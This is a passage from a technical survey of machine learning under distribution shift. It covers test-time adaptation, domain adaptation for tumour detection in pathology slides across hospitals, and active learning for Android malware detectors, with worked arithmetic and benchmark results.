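*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified three conditions that make the statistics unreliable: small batches, uneven class frequencies and a mixture of corruptions in one batch. When given one image at a time, Tent scored 0.6% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, compared with 36.2% for the unadapted network. Networks that normalise each image separately, such as vision transformers, handle all three conditions better, but on severe corruptions they too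 can end up predicting the same class for every image.

Niu and colleagues noticed that just before such a collapse the gradients become very large, then shrink almost to zero. Their method, SAR, filters out high-entropy images, which tend to produce the large gradients. For the remaining images, it finds the small change in weights that would raise entropy the most and computes the gradient at the changed weights. This steers the network towards weights where a bad update does little damage. If the average entropy becomes suspiciously low, SAR restores the original weights.

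Mixed batches have a further problem that better statistics would not solve. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoETTA*, adapted a network with Tent to each of the 15 corruptions separately and compared the resulting changes in the weights. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69, and one corruption's change had a similarity close to 0 with some of the others. A single update for a mixed batch is therefore a compromise between the changes that suit each corruption. They cite a strong earlier method whose accuracy dropped from 71.3% on separate corruptions to 65.9% on a mixture. MoETTA keeps several sets of normalisation weights and chooses one for each image.

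### Adapting against the clock

Tent adds a backward pass to every prediction. On the graphics card that Sreeram and colleagues used, a batch of 64 images takes 39 milliseconds without adaptation, 97 with Tent, 160 with CMF and 195 with SAR. For images processed one at a time, *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports 1.3 hours for all 15 corruptions without adaptation, 2.8 with Tent and 12.0 with SAR.

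Most experiments ignore the time that adaptation takes, because the next batch arrives only after adaptation has finished. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) introduced a stream in which images keep arriving during adaptation, so a slower method adapts to fewer of them. Sreeram and colleagues extended the idea to 16 scenarios of three types: images that arrive at a fixed rate, users who lose patience, and a fixed amount of extra computing time. They ran each scenario on 15 corruptions, for a total of 240 tests.

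Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, it lost 211 of the 240 tests, and in 79 it did worse than no adaptation. ETA won 103 of the tests with time limits, though it had not won on any corruption without them.

The arithmetic is simplest for the fixed rate. A batch that arrives while the system is busy is lost and counts as wrong. If a method serves a share α of the batches with accuracy a, its overall score is α · a. The unadapted network serves every batch with accuracy a₀, so adaptation pays only if

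a > a₀ / α

Suppose the unadapted network classifies 300 of 1,000 images correctly, or 30%. To do better, a method that has time for only 500 of them must classify more than 300 correctly, or more than 60%, which is double the unadapted network's accuracy. On the images that are too bright, the unadapted network scores 59.1%, so the method would need more than 118%, which is impossible.

At the highest rate, images arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them:

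| Method | Batches served | Accuracy on those | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New statistics only | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

At a quarter of this rate, every method but SAR has time to finish, and the ranking is almost the same as without time limits. For video surveillance, Sreeram and colleagues estimate that the faster rate corresponds to about 53 cameras per graphics card and the slower one to 13, so a team can make time for adaptation by using four times as many graphics cards.

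In the tests with a computing budget, the gradient methods used up their one extra second per corruption within about 20 batches, and the network then continued with frozen weights. With all but one of these methods, accuracy then fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing, because the new statistics came from too few images. The exception, SHOT-IM, had kept the statistics from training and stayed at 32.2%.

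Time limits do less harm if a second model can classify images while the first is still adapting. The 2023 protocol passes the skipped images to a model that does not stop to adapt, so a slow method misses some updates, but every image still gets a prediction. This requires running two models side by side, which a small device may not be able to do.

### Natural shifts and brain signals

Synthetic corruptions are convenient because, unlike most real shifts, they don't change the labels or the mix of classes. In three of the four streams of dated photographs, test-time adaptation did worse than ordinary training on late labels.

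*Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested three methods on electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It used four versions of large networks pretrained on EEG and five datasets for tasks such as detecting seizures and classifying sleep stages. The shifts ranged from new patients to a device worn in the ear, a type of device absent from all the networks' training data.

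Tent and SHOT, which retrains the layers that extract features, often made the predictions worse. T3A was the steadiest method. It takes no gradient steps, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its template for each class with the average features of the test examples assigned to that class. On the ear recordings, T3A raised balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points for three of the four networks and lowered it by 0.5 points for the fourth. Tent lowered it for all four, by 0.1 to 6.4 points.

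T3A's largest average gain was 18.9 points, for one network on seizure detection. But all three methods made results worse on a dataset of normal and abnormal recordings, and many of T3A's gains disappear under other measures. Lee and colleagues tested only general-purpose methods and did not isolate the cause of the failures, so methods designed for brain signals may do better.

### Which shifts it can handle

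Test-time adaptation can recover much of the accuracy lost to covariate shift if the network is still right often enough for its confidence to be a useful guide. When batches are large and varied, recomputing the normalization statistics is a fairly safe first step that takes little computation.

Label shift tends to mislead methods that use batch statistics, because they treat a change in the mix of classes as a change in appearance. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested adaptation on time-stamped satellite images with uneven classes, where Tent, SAR and two other methods did worse than the unadapted network. The paper proposes a method that instead tracks gradual change in the last layer, and this method did best on both the satellite images and the yearbook portraits. If each class still looks the same, the confusion-matrix calculation described earlier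 is a more direct remedy and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

Test-time adaptation cannot correct concept drift. Maharana and colleagues, whose survey covers only methods for covariate shift, give the example of a road surface whose features meant "safe" in dry weather but mean "unsafe" in wet weather. Lowering the entropy would only increase the network's confidence that the road is safe.

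### Estimating the risk without labels

An operator who adapts a model without labels also needs to know when the model has stopped working. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm that estimates a lower limit on the error rate from the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus the highest probability it assigns to any class.

The alarm flags every prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Some flagged predictions are right and some unflagged ones are wrong, so

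error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

Without labels, only the first term is known. Schirmer and colleagues replace the second with its value on 1,000 labelled examples from the source data, and drop the third. This gives a valid lower limit as long as correct predictions are not flagged much more often than before, or the missed errors offset the increase.

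Suppose the model got 20% of the labelled examples wrong and flagged 23% of them, made up of 17% it got wrong and 6% it got right. If it now flags 45% of the stream, its error rate is at least 45 − 6 = 39%. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, after allowing a margin for sampling error, exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, usually 5 points. If the assumption holds, the margins are wide enough to keep the chance of a false alarm below 20% over a stream of any length.

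Tent makes a network more confident over time, so a fixed threshold would flag less and less. The method chooses a new threshold after each update by running the adapted network on the same 1,000 labelled examples. This is probably also how it can detect a collapsed network, which is confident about the stream but wrong on those examples.

For every adaptation method tested, the alarm went off within 25 batches of severely noisy ImageNet images. It also went off when errors rose on the yearbook portraits, and when Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused a collapse by setting the learning rate too high. It did not go off on clean images, or on satellite images whose error rate rose but remained within the tolerance.

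The alarm requires some labelled source data, which the strictest form of test-time adaptation does not use. It can also go off late, because it tracks the average error since the start of the stream. Checking its assumption requires labels from the new data. Under concept drift, the alarm may never go off, because the correct answers can change without a change in the model's uncertainty.

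## Finding tumours in slides from a new hospital: domain adaptation with restricted data

Test-time adaptation suits a camera that nobody will check again. A hospital that wants to use a tumour detector built elsewhere usually has more resources: a few weeks before the system goes live, an archive of its own slides, and pathologists who could label some of them. But privacy rules may stop the hospital from seeing the detector's training data or sending its own records to the developer.

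Much of the research on this problem uses lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. A surgeon removes the node that cancer cells would reach first, a laboratory slices and stains it, and a pathologist looks for tumour cells under a microscope. A scan of one slide has about ten billion pixels, and the tumour on it may be a single cell.

### The Camelyon17 task

*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes the Camelyon17 collection, which has 200 slides from each of five Dutch centres. Each laboratory has its own staining procedure, so similar tissue comes out in different colours. In the sample images of *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), slides from Utrecht are markedly more purple than slides from the Radboud hospital in Nijmegen. Scanners add further differences. One machine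 at Radboud scanned the slides from three centres, and the other two centres used machines from other manufacturers.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real distribution shifts, turned part of this collection into a classification task. They cut 50 slides into patches of 96 × 96 pixels, and the model must predict whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches. A fourth supplies 34,904 patches for choosing settings, and a fifth, picked because its patches looked the most different, supplies 85,054 for the final test. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) points out that the public data identify the hospitals only by number, so it is unclear whether the fifth one used a different scanner or only a different stain.

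Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A standard network reached 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. At the fifth, the standard deviation was 6.4 points across training runs that differed only in their random starting point. To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides, with labels, into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which means that much of the drop comes from the change of hospital.

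### Weighting the source examples

A tumour cell is still a tumour cell in a different dye, so this is mostly covariate shift. The classical correction gives each labelled source example x the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

so that the weighted source error equals the error the model would make on the target. Suppose the training hospitals supplied 800 pale patches and 200 dark ones, and at the new hospital 20% of patches are pale and 80% dark. Each pale patch gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and each dark patch a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weights can change which of two classifiers looks better:

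| | Error on pale patches | Error on dark patches | Source error, unweighted | Source error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Classifier B | 15% | 10% | 14% | 11% |

Ordinary training would choose A, although B makes fewer than half as many mistakes at the new hospital. In practice the two densities are unknown, so teams estimate the weights with the source-or-target classifier described earlier. If they train it on equal numbers of source and target patches, a patch with predicted probability d of coming from the target gets a weight of d / (1 − d). For a dark patch d is 0.8, so the weight is again 4.

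Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. The 200 dark patches now carry 80% of the total weight, so by the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 patches are equivalent to only about 308 equally weighted ones. In the worst case, a large network can tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly by colour alone, and nearly every source patch gets a weight close to zero.

### Matching features

A team can also change how the network represents patches, instead of choosing among source patches. The early layers turn a patch into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer turns the features into a diagnosis. The reasoning is that if features from the two hospitals have the same distribution, a last layer that works for one hospital should work for the other.

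CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty to the training loss. In the version that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested, the penalty is

‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + ‖C_S − C_T‖²

where μ is the mean of the features and C their covariance matrix, for source and target. With a single feature whose mean is 10 and variance 4 on source patches, and 6 and 1 on target patches, the penalty is 4² + 3² = 25. Training lowers this number and the error on the labelled source patches together.

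DANN, an adversarial training method, replaces the formula with a second network. This network learns to predict from the features whether a patch comes from the source or the target, and the early layers are trained to make that prediction fail.

### The Ben-David bound

Both methods draw on a theorem in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any yes-or-no classifier h from a chosen class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

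ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + 4 √((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

- **ε_T(h)** is the error on the target, which the team wants to know.
- **ε_S(h)** is the error on the source, which the team can estimate from its labels.
- **d(S, T)** measures how different the two sets of inputs look to this class of classifiers. Take two classifiers from the class and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. d is twice the largest gap between these two rates.
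- **The square-root term** allows for estimating d from samples of m unlabelled inputs per side. V is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility introduced earlier. With V = 10, m = 600,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.09.
- **λ** is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. Measuring it would take target labels.

A team can estimate d by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals apart. If the best classifier errs on 10% of the patches from each hospital, the estimate is 2 · (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. Strictly, the classifier must be flexible enough to represent the disagreements between any two members of the class. With a source error of 7%, the bound on target error is then at least 87%. That is useless as a forecast, but the bound still shows which quantities a method can change. Feature matching lowers ε_S and d, and relies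 on λ staying small.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that matching can itself make λ large. In its example, every input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. A classifier that answers "positive" between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right, so λ = 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they match exactly and d = 0. But source inputs are now positive above 0.5 and target inputs below it. Any classifier that is right about a value in one domain is therefore wrong about it in the other, and its two error rates add up to 100%.

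Different class frequencies cause a similar failure without any such reversal. Suppose half the source patches contain tumour but only 5% of the target patches do. If the features match perfectly, any classifier that uses them flags the same share q of both sets. Its source error is at least |q − 0.5| and its target error at least |q − 0.05|, so the two errors add up to at least 0.45 for any q. A classifier with no source errors would therefore be wrong on at least 45% of the target patches. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. According to *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), this bound means that better matching increases the combined error when class frequencies differ.

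### Self-training and pretraining

Self-training uses pseudo-labels on the new hospital's patches. The Pseudo-Label method generates new ones in every batch and trains only on those that are confident. FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of a patch and trains the network to give the same answer on a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student works more slowly. It trains a "teacher" network fully on the labelled source patches, uses it to label all the target patches, and then trains a "student" on both sets with heavy alterations. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

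In SwAV, a pretraining method, the network first learns to place altered copies of the same unlabelled patch in the same cluster. The team then fine-tunes it on the labelled source patches. By then, the network has already learned features that suit the new hospital's stain, provided that the alterations included changes of colour.

### The WILDS 2.0 comparison

Sagawa and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight of the WILDS datasets and carefully tuned every method, running more than 600 experiments. For Camelyon17, they added about three million unlabelled patches, 600,030 of them from the fifth hospital.

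| Method | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, fifth hospital | Standard deviation between runs, fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8% | 70.8% | 7.2 |
| Ordinary training with altered images | 90.6% | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| CORAL | 90.4% | 77.9% | 6.6 |
| DANN | 86.9% | 68.4% | 9.2 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3% | 67.7% | 8.2 |
| FixMatch | 91.3% | 71.0% | 4.9 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2% | 86.7% | 1.7 |
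| SwAV pretraining | 92.3% | 91.4% | 2.0 |

Randomly altering the training images, including their colours, gained 11 points without any data from the fifth hospital. The six methods below that row combined the same alterations with the unlabelled slides, and four of them did worse than the alterations alone. SwAV nearly closed the gap between the hospitals. Results from Noisy Student and SwAV also varied much less between training runs, which matters to a hospital that will install only one model.

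Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch suffers because it produces pseudo-labels from the start of training, when the network is still often wrong. Differences in class frequencies may also have contributed. The labelled patches were half tumour, but the unlabelled patches were sampled at random from slides on which typically about 95% of the tissue is normal. CORAL and DANN were therefore matching two sets with very different shares of tumour. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets, including Camelyon17, and deliberately varied the target's class frequencies. When these changed severely, the methods often did worse than a model trained on the source alone. They often recovered 2 to 10 points when the classes were sampled in equal numbers during training, using pseudo-labels for the target, and the final classifier was then adjusted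 to an estimate of the target's class frequencies.

Elsewhere in WILDS 2.0, unlabelled data clearly helped only on satellite images of land use. There, Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%, while training on the true labels of the same extra images raised it to 58.7%. No method beat ordinary training on wildlife photographs, crop images, molecules or maps of poverty, and on text the differences were negligible.

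An accuracy of 91.4% is still far too low for clinical use. If errors are equally common on both kinds of patch, a slide with 950 normal and 50 tumour patches would yield about 82 false alarms and 46 correct ones.

### What pathology foundation models changed

Pathology teams now use pretraining, which worked well with SwAV, on a much larger scale. A pathology foundation model is a large network that a company or university has pretrained on slides from many hospitals, usually without diagnoses. A hospital can download it and train a small classifier on top instead of pretraining its own network. The WILDS 2.0 figures therefore show which ideas worked at the time, but they are no longer a guide to the results a new project should expect.

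Foundation models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) compared such models on tissue from several scanners and found that the scanner still influenced the results. Researchers now often measure the effect directly in the features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses the robustness index from PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 tissue and cancer types from 34 medical centres. Roughly, the index takes the patches whose features are closest to those of a given patch, and compares how many show the same tissue from a different hospital with how many show different tissue from the same hospital. A low value means that the network groups patches by hospital.

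Newer work corrects this after pretraining. Carloni and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of some examples together and pushes others apart, while the network trains for a particular diagnosis. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead applies a small update to the foundation model itself, using public images of matched tissue under different stains and scanners. The update made existing models more robust and improved their performance on most diagnostic tasks. Later steps may undo these gains. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) addresses the loss of scanner robustness when a foundation model is compressed into a smaller one, and how to recover it.

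Evaluation has improved as well. WILDS always tests on the same hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because it was unusual. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026) uses 492 Camelyon17 slides with corrected labels and holds out each of the five centres in turn, so its results depend less on the choice of test hospital. But the Camelyon slides have been public for years, so anyone testing a foundation model on them should first check that they were not in its pretraining data.

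### When the records cannot leave the hospital

Everything so far except a downloaded foundation model requires someone to hold both hospitals' slides. Where the rules forbid that, the training hospital can still send the model. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced the best-known way to adapt it, SHOT (source hypothesis transfer):

1. The training hospital trains a network on its labelled slides and sends only the weights.
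2. The new hospital freezes the last layer, which holds the decision rule, and retrains the earlier layers on its own unlabelled patches.
3. The retraining raises a score, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The score is high when the network is sure about each patch but does not give every patch the same answer.
4. At intervals, the method averages the features of the patches in each predicted class, relabels every patch according to the nearest average, and also trains on these pseudo-labels.

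This score prevents the collapse seen with Tent, but it rewards false alarms when tumour is rare. Suppose 5% of the new hospital's patches contain tumour and all predictions are fully confident. Calling every patch normal scores 0, labelling every patch correctly scores 0.20, and calling half the patches tumour scores 0.69. A hospital that knows roughly what share of patches contain tumour could penalise departures from that share instead of rewarding an even split.

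SHOT matched or beat the leading methods of its time at recognising digits and everyday objects, where the classes are usually more balanced, but it often made predictions worse in the EEG tests described earlier. It also adapts without the labelled source patches, which the other methods use to keep the network tied to correct answers. The training hospital could partly make up for this by sending the mean and covariance of its features with the model. These are enough for a CORAL-style penalty and reveal much less than the images.

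Federated training keeps the records in place from the start. A coordinator sends the current network to every hospital, each hospital trains it for a while on its own slides, and the coordinator averages the results in proportion to the amount of data. If a weight becomes 0.50 at a hospital with 30 slides and 0.80 at one with 10, the new value is 0.575. This process repeats, perhaps a hundred times. The network in Koh and colleagues' experiments has about seven million weights, or 28 megabytes, so a hundred rounds in both directions transfer about 5.6 gigabytes per hospital, less than the size of three slides from the Camelyon collection.

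Averaging can produce a network that fits every hospital a little worse than one trained on pooled slides, because each hospital's training tunes the network to its own stain. Each hospital also needs computers and staff for the training. Federated training alone does not adapt the model to a new hospital without labels, which can join only the steps that need no labels, such as pretraining. Neither approach guarantees privacy, because the weights can still leak training examples.

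### How many labels make the difference

Labelling tumour patches takes much more work than labelling whole slides. Routine care already produces whole-slide diagnoses, and Litjens and colleagues took their initial slide labels from existing pathology reports. The patch labels in WILDS need an outline of every tumour, which nobody draws in routine work. For Camelyon17, trained observers outlined tumours on only 50 of the 1,000 slides, and a second person checked each one. They also used an extra tissue section stained for cytokeratin, a protein that makes the tumour cells stand out.

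A few slides from the new hospital with tumours outlined can reduce the need for more complex methods. With one such slide, Koh and colleagues' plain network reached 82.9% accuracy. That gain was about as large as the one Sagawa and colleagues got by altering the images, but the result was well short of SwAV's 91.4%. How many outlined slides the plain network would need to match SwAV is unknown, because Koh and colleagues stopped at one to keep enough for testing.

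Ben-David and colleagues analyse the choice by letting a team minimise

α · (target error) + (1 − α) · (source error)

on whatever labels it has. With α near 1, the difference between hospitals hardly matters, but the model depends on a few noisy labels. As a rough guide, the error from having only n target labels shrinks like √(V/n), while the error from the difference between hospitals stays at some value A however many source labels there are. Target labels alone are then enough once n exceeds about V/A². With V = 100, that is 2,500 labels if A = 0.2 and 40,000 if A = 0.05. So the better a foundation model or an unlabelled method narrows the gap, the more labels it takes to make that help unnecessary.

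The n in this formula counts independent examples. The slide that Koh and colleagues added supplied about 5,000 patches, but they all came from one piece of tissue and one staining run, so they count as far fewer than 5,000 independent examples. Labelling some patches on each of ten slides therefore usually improves a model more than labelling every patch on one. *AI-augmented pathology* describes a detector trained on patches from ten local slides, half of them with metastases, and a version in which Dutch Camelyon patches made up half the training data. *Uncertainty-guided annotation enhances segmentation with the human-in-the-loop* (2024) starts from a model trained only on Radboud slides and uses a form of active learning, selecting the patches from all five centres that the model is least certain about.

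### What regulators require before an update

A company that sells a tumour detector in the United States can't simply install an adapted version, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device and normally requires a new submission for a significant change. If the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the company can make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one. The current guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued as final on 18 August 2025 after an earlier final version in December 2024. FDA guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

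According to Vecchione's article on the December version, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, a plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For a tumour detector, the modification might be to retrain the network whenever a customer installs a new scanner. The method would specify in advance which slides to collect and what accuracy the new version must reach, and the impact assessment would cover risks such as missing more tumours at hospitals that kept their old scanners. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

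Such a plan suits methods that produce one finished version at a time, such as fine-tuning a foundation model or completing a federated training run, because the company can test that version before anyone uses it. The plan is harder to apply to a model that adapts during use, because its weights may change between patients, leaving no tested version.

Validation also requires labels, even for methods that adapt without them. Suppose the plan requires evidence that the detector finds at least 90% of slides with metastases, and the new version finds 95% in testing. By the usual approximation, the test needs about 73 such slides for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 90%. If one slide in five contains metastases, the hospital has to collect about 365 slides, many more than the ten that might be enough for training. Slide-level testing needs only the diagnosis of each slide,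 which the hospital's pathologists produce anyway.

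## Detecting Android malware: labels that cost analysts' time and keep changing

A hospital can label a few slides once, before its tumour detector goes live, but a company that screens phone apps for malicious software (malware) needs new labels every month because malware writers keep changing their code to get past the detector. Analysts have time to examine only a small share of new apps. Verdicts from commercial antivirus programs take less of the analysts' time, but they are often wrong at first.

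### Why detectors age

Most detectors in this research extract features from an app's code without running it, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. A classifier then learns which combinations of features are associated with malware.

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) describes how those combinations change. Malware authors add functions, disguise old code and create new families, which are groups of malicious programs built from shared code. Legitimate apps also change with each release. The F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and recall R is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

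A malicious app stays malicious, so most old labels remain correct, and old malware families often return in modified form. But the detector classifies apps only by their features. If a new family requests the same permissions as an ordinary photo editor, the correct label for those features has changed, which is concept drift in the narrow sense.

### Testing in time order

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that the way researchers divided their data explained much of the success of Android malware detectors, whose published F1 scores of up to 0.99 had for years made the problem look solved. The usual method was tenfold cross-validation, which splits the apps at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Variants of one family then end up on both sides of the split, so the detector is tested on close copies of apps it was trained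 on. It also learns from apps released after the ones it is tested on.

They re-ran two well-known detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malware:

| How the apps were divided | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, tenfold | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
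| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches real use. In the third row, a detector can score well by recognising an app's age, for instance from a call to a system function that did not exist when the malware was written.

The share of malware in the test data also affects the scores. Estimates for Android range from 6% to 18.8%, but some experiments used mostly malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share to 90% in both training and test data, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96. At that share, flagging every app would give a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, so DREBIN did no better than flagging everything. With 10% malware, flagging every app gives an F1 of only 0.18.

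Regular retraining does not completely solve the problem. According to the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024), retrained detectors may still perform unevenly over time, so a good yearly average can hide bad months.

### Active learning, one month at a time

Chen and colleagues tested detectors in time order with a fixed monthly quota of labels. The basic loop has six steps:

1. The detector gives each of the month's new apps a probability of being malware.
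2. An algorithm scores the uncertainty of each prediction as one minus the larger of the two class probabilities. An app with a 55% chance of being malware scores 0.45, and one with a 98% chance scores 0.02.
3. The algorithm selects the highest-scoring apps until it fills the quota.
4. Analysts label each selected app as malicious or legitimate, and name the family if it is malicious.
5. The team adds these apps to the training set and updates the detector.
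6. The updated detector screens the next month's apps, and its mistakes on them count as the result.

The fifth step can retrain the network from scratch or continue from its current weights. New labels make up less than 1% of the training set, so they have little influence on a network trained from scratch. If training continues from the current weights, the network already fits the old apps, so the new apps produce the largest errors and therefore the largest corrections. With 200 labels a month, continuing from the current weights alone cut the share of malware that a plain neural network missed from 19.7% to 15.9%.

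Their own method changes both the network and the uncertainty score. The network is trained to place apps in a space where members of the same malware family are very close together, different malware families are within a distance m of each other, and malicious and legitimate apps are at least 2m apart. The uncertainty score measures how badly a new app's position breaks these rules, assuming its predicted label is right. Suppose m is 1 and the network predicts "malicious" for an app that lies 1.2 from its malicious neighbours and 1.0 from its legitimate ones. The score is (1.2 − 1) + (2 − 1.0) = 1.2. An app deep inside the malicious cluster scores 0.

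The table compares this method with the strongest older one in most tests, a linear classifier that picks apps by ordinary uncertainty. The figures are the share of malware missed:

| Labels a month | 2013–2018 apps, linear | 2013–2018 apps, new method | 2020–2021 apps, linear | 2020–2021 apps, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
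| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

A detector trained on 2012 apps and never updated missed an average of 38% of malware over the following years. Both methods wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of legitimate apps. More labels usually helped, but on the newer apps the new method did no better with 200 labels a month than with 50, and with 400 it still missed more than a fifth of malware.

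### What uncertainty sampling misses

Uncertainty sampling picks apps near the boundary between the two classes, so it cannot find malware that the detector classifies as legitimate with high confidence. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor, which locks a phone's owner out until they pay, made up 47% of the malware the detectors missed. Both the linear classifier and the new method misclassified every Mecor app. Uncertainty sampling selected none of them for the rest of the year, and the linear classifier's F1 stayed low. The new method picked some in June because their positions were unusual, and its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month.

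An older method that selects the apps farthest from every known family usually did worse than plain uncertainty sampling. *SEED* reports that this is probably because most apps are legitimate and these change too, so the farthest apps are mostly harmless. Training on them biased the detector towards "legitimate". *SEED* uses half the labelling quota on the apps closest to known malware and half on those closest to known legitimate apps. This keeps the labels balanced, but an app that resembles neither group may never reach an analyst.

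A team could also reserve part of the quota for randomly chosen apps. Based on the 2014 figures, Mecor appears to have accounted for roughly 64 of 4,900 apps in June. Twenty random picks a month would have had a 23% chance of including at least one Mecor app in the first month, and about a 79% chance over six months if the family stayed equally common. Random selection is slow, but it does not depend on the detector's output.

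Attackers can also exploit the way active learning chooses apps for analysts to label. Chen and colleagues warn that someone could submit apps designed to score as uncertain. Analysts would label them correctly, but training on them could still gradually shift the classifier's decision boundary and let other malware through. Defending active learning against this is an open problem.

### Verdicts that take months to settle

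Researchers rarely have analysts to label their datasets, so they usually take labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag it. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as legitimate if none did.

Early counts are unreliable because the engines also take time to detect new malware. Suppose one engine flags an app in its first week, three flag it after a month and nine after three months. A team that treated every app with fewer than four flags as legitimate would mislabel this one for at least a month. According to *SEED*, verdicts can take weeks to several months to stabilise. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this takes about a year, so they left out apps from after 2016.

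Waiting for stable verdicts makes a dataset's labels more accurate, but the experiment then doesn't measure the effect of labels that arrive late or change. Chen and colleagues simulated their analysts with VirusTotal verdicts collected years later, so every label was available immediately and treated as correct. For the 2019–2021 data, they also excluded apps that 1 to 15 engines flagged. These apps are probably the hardest to judge, so error rates in real use are likely to be higher than those above.

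Late labels also waste part of the labelling quota. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, explain that while a label is pending, the model does not change and keeps selecting similar examples for labelling. They estimate each pending label from the three nearest labelled examples, giving more weight to recent ones, and use the estimate when choosing what to label next. On nine small non-malware data streams, accuracy fell as the delay grew, but their method consistently beat the best earlier one.

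They also moved more of the labelling to the time just after a detected change without raising the total. The quota rises to four times its normal size for the first seventh of a period and falls to half for the rest. A team with 200 labels a month would use 800 in the first month after an alarm and 100 in each of the next six, keeping the seven-month total at 1,400. The alarm has to be based on the inputs, because alarms based on labelled errors worked well only when the team labelled more than a quarter of the stream.

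### SEED: keeping new labels out of the memory

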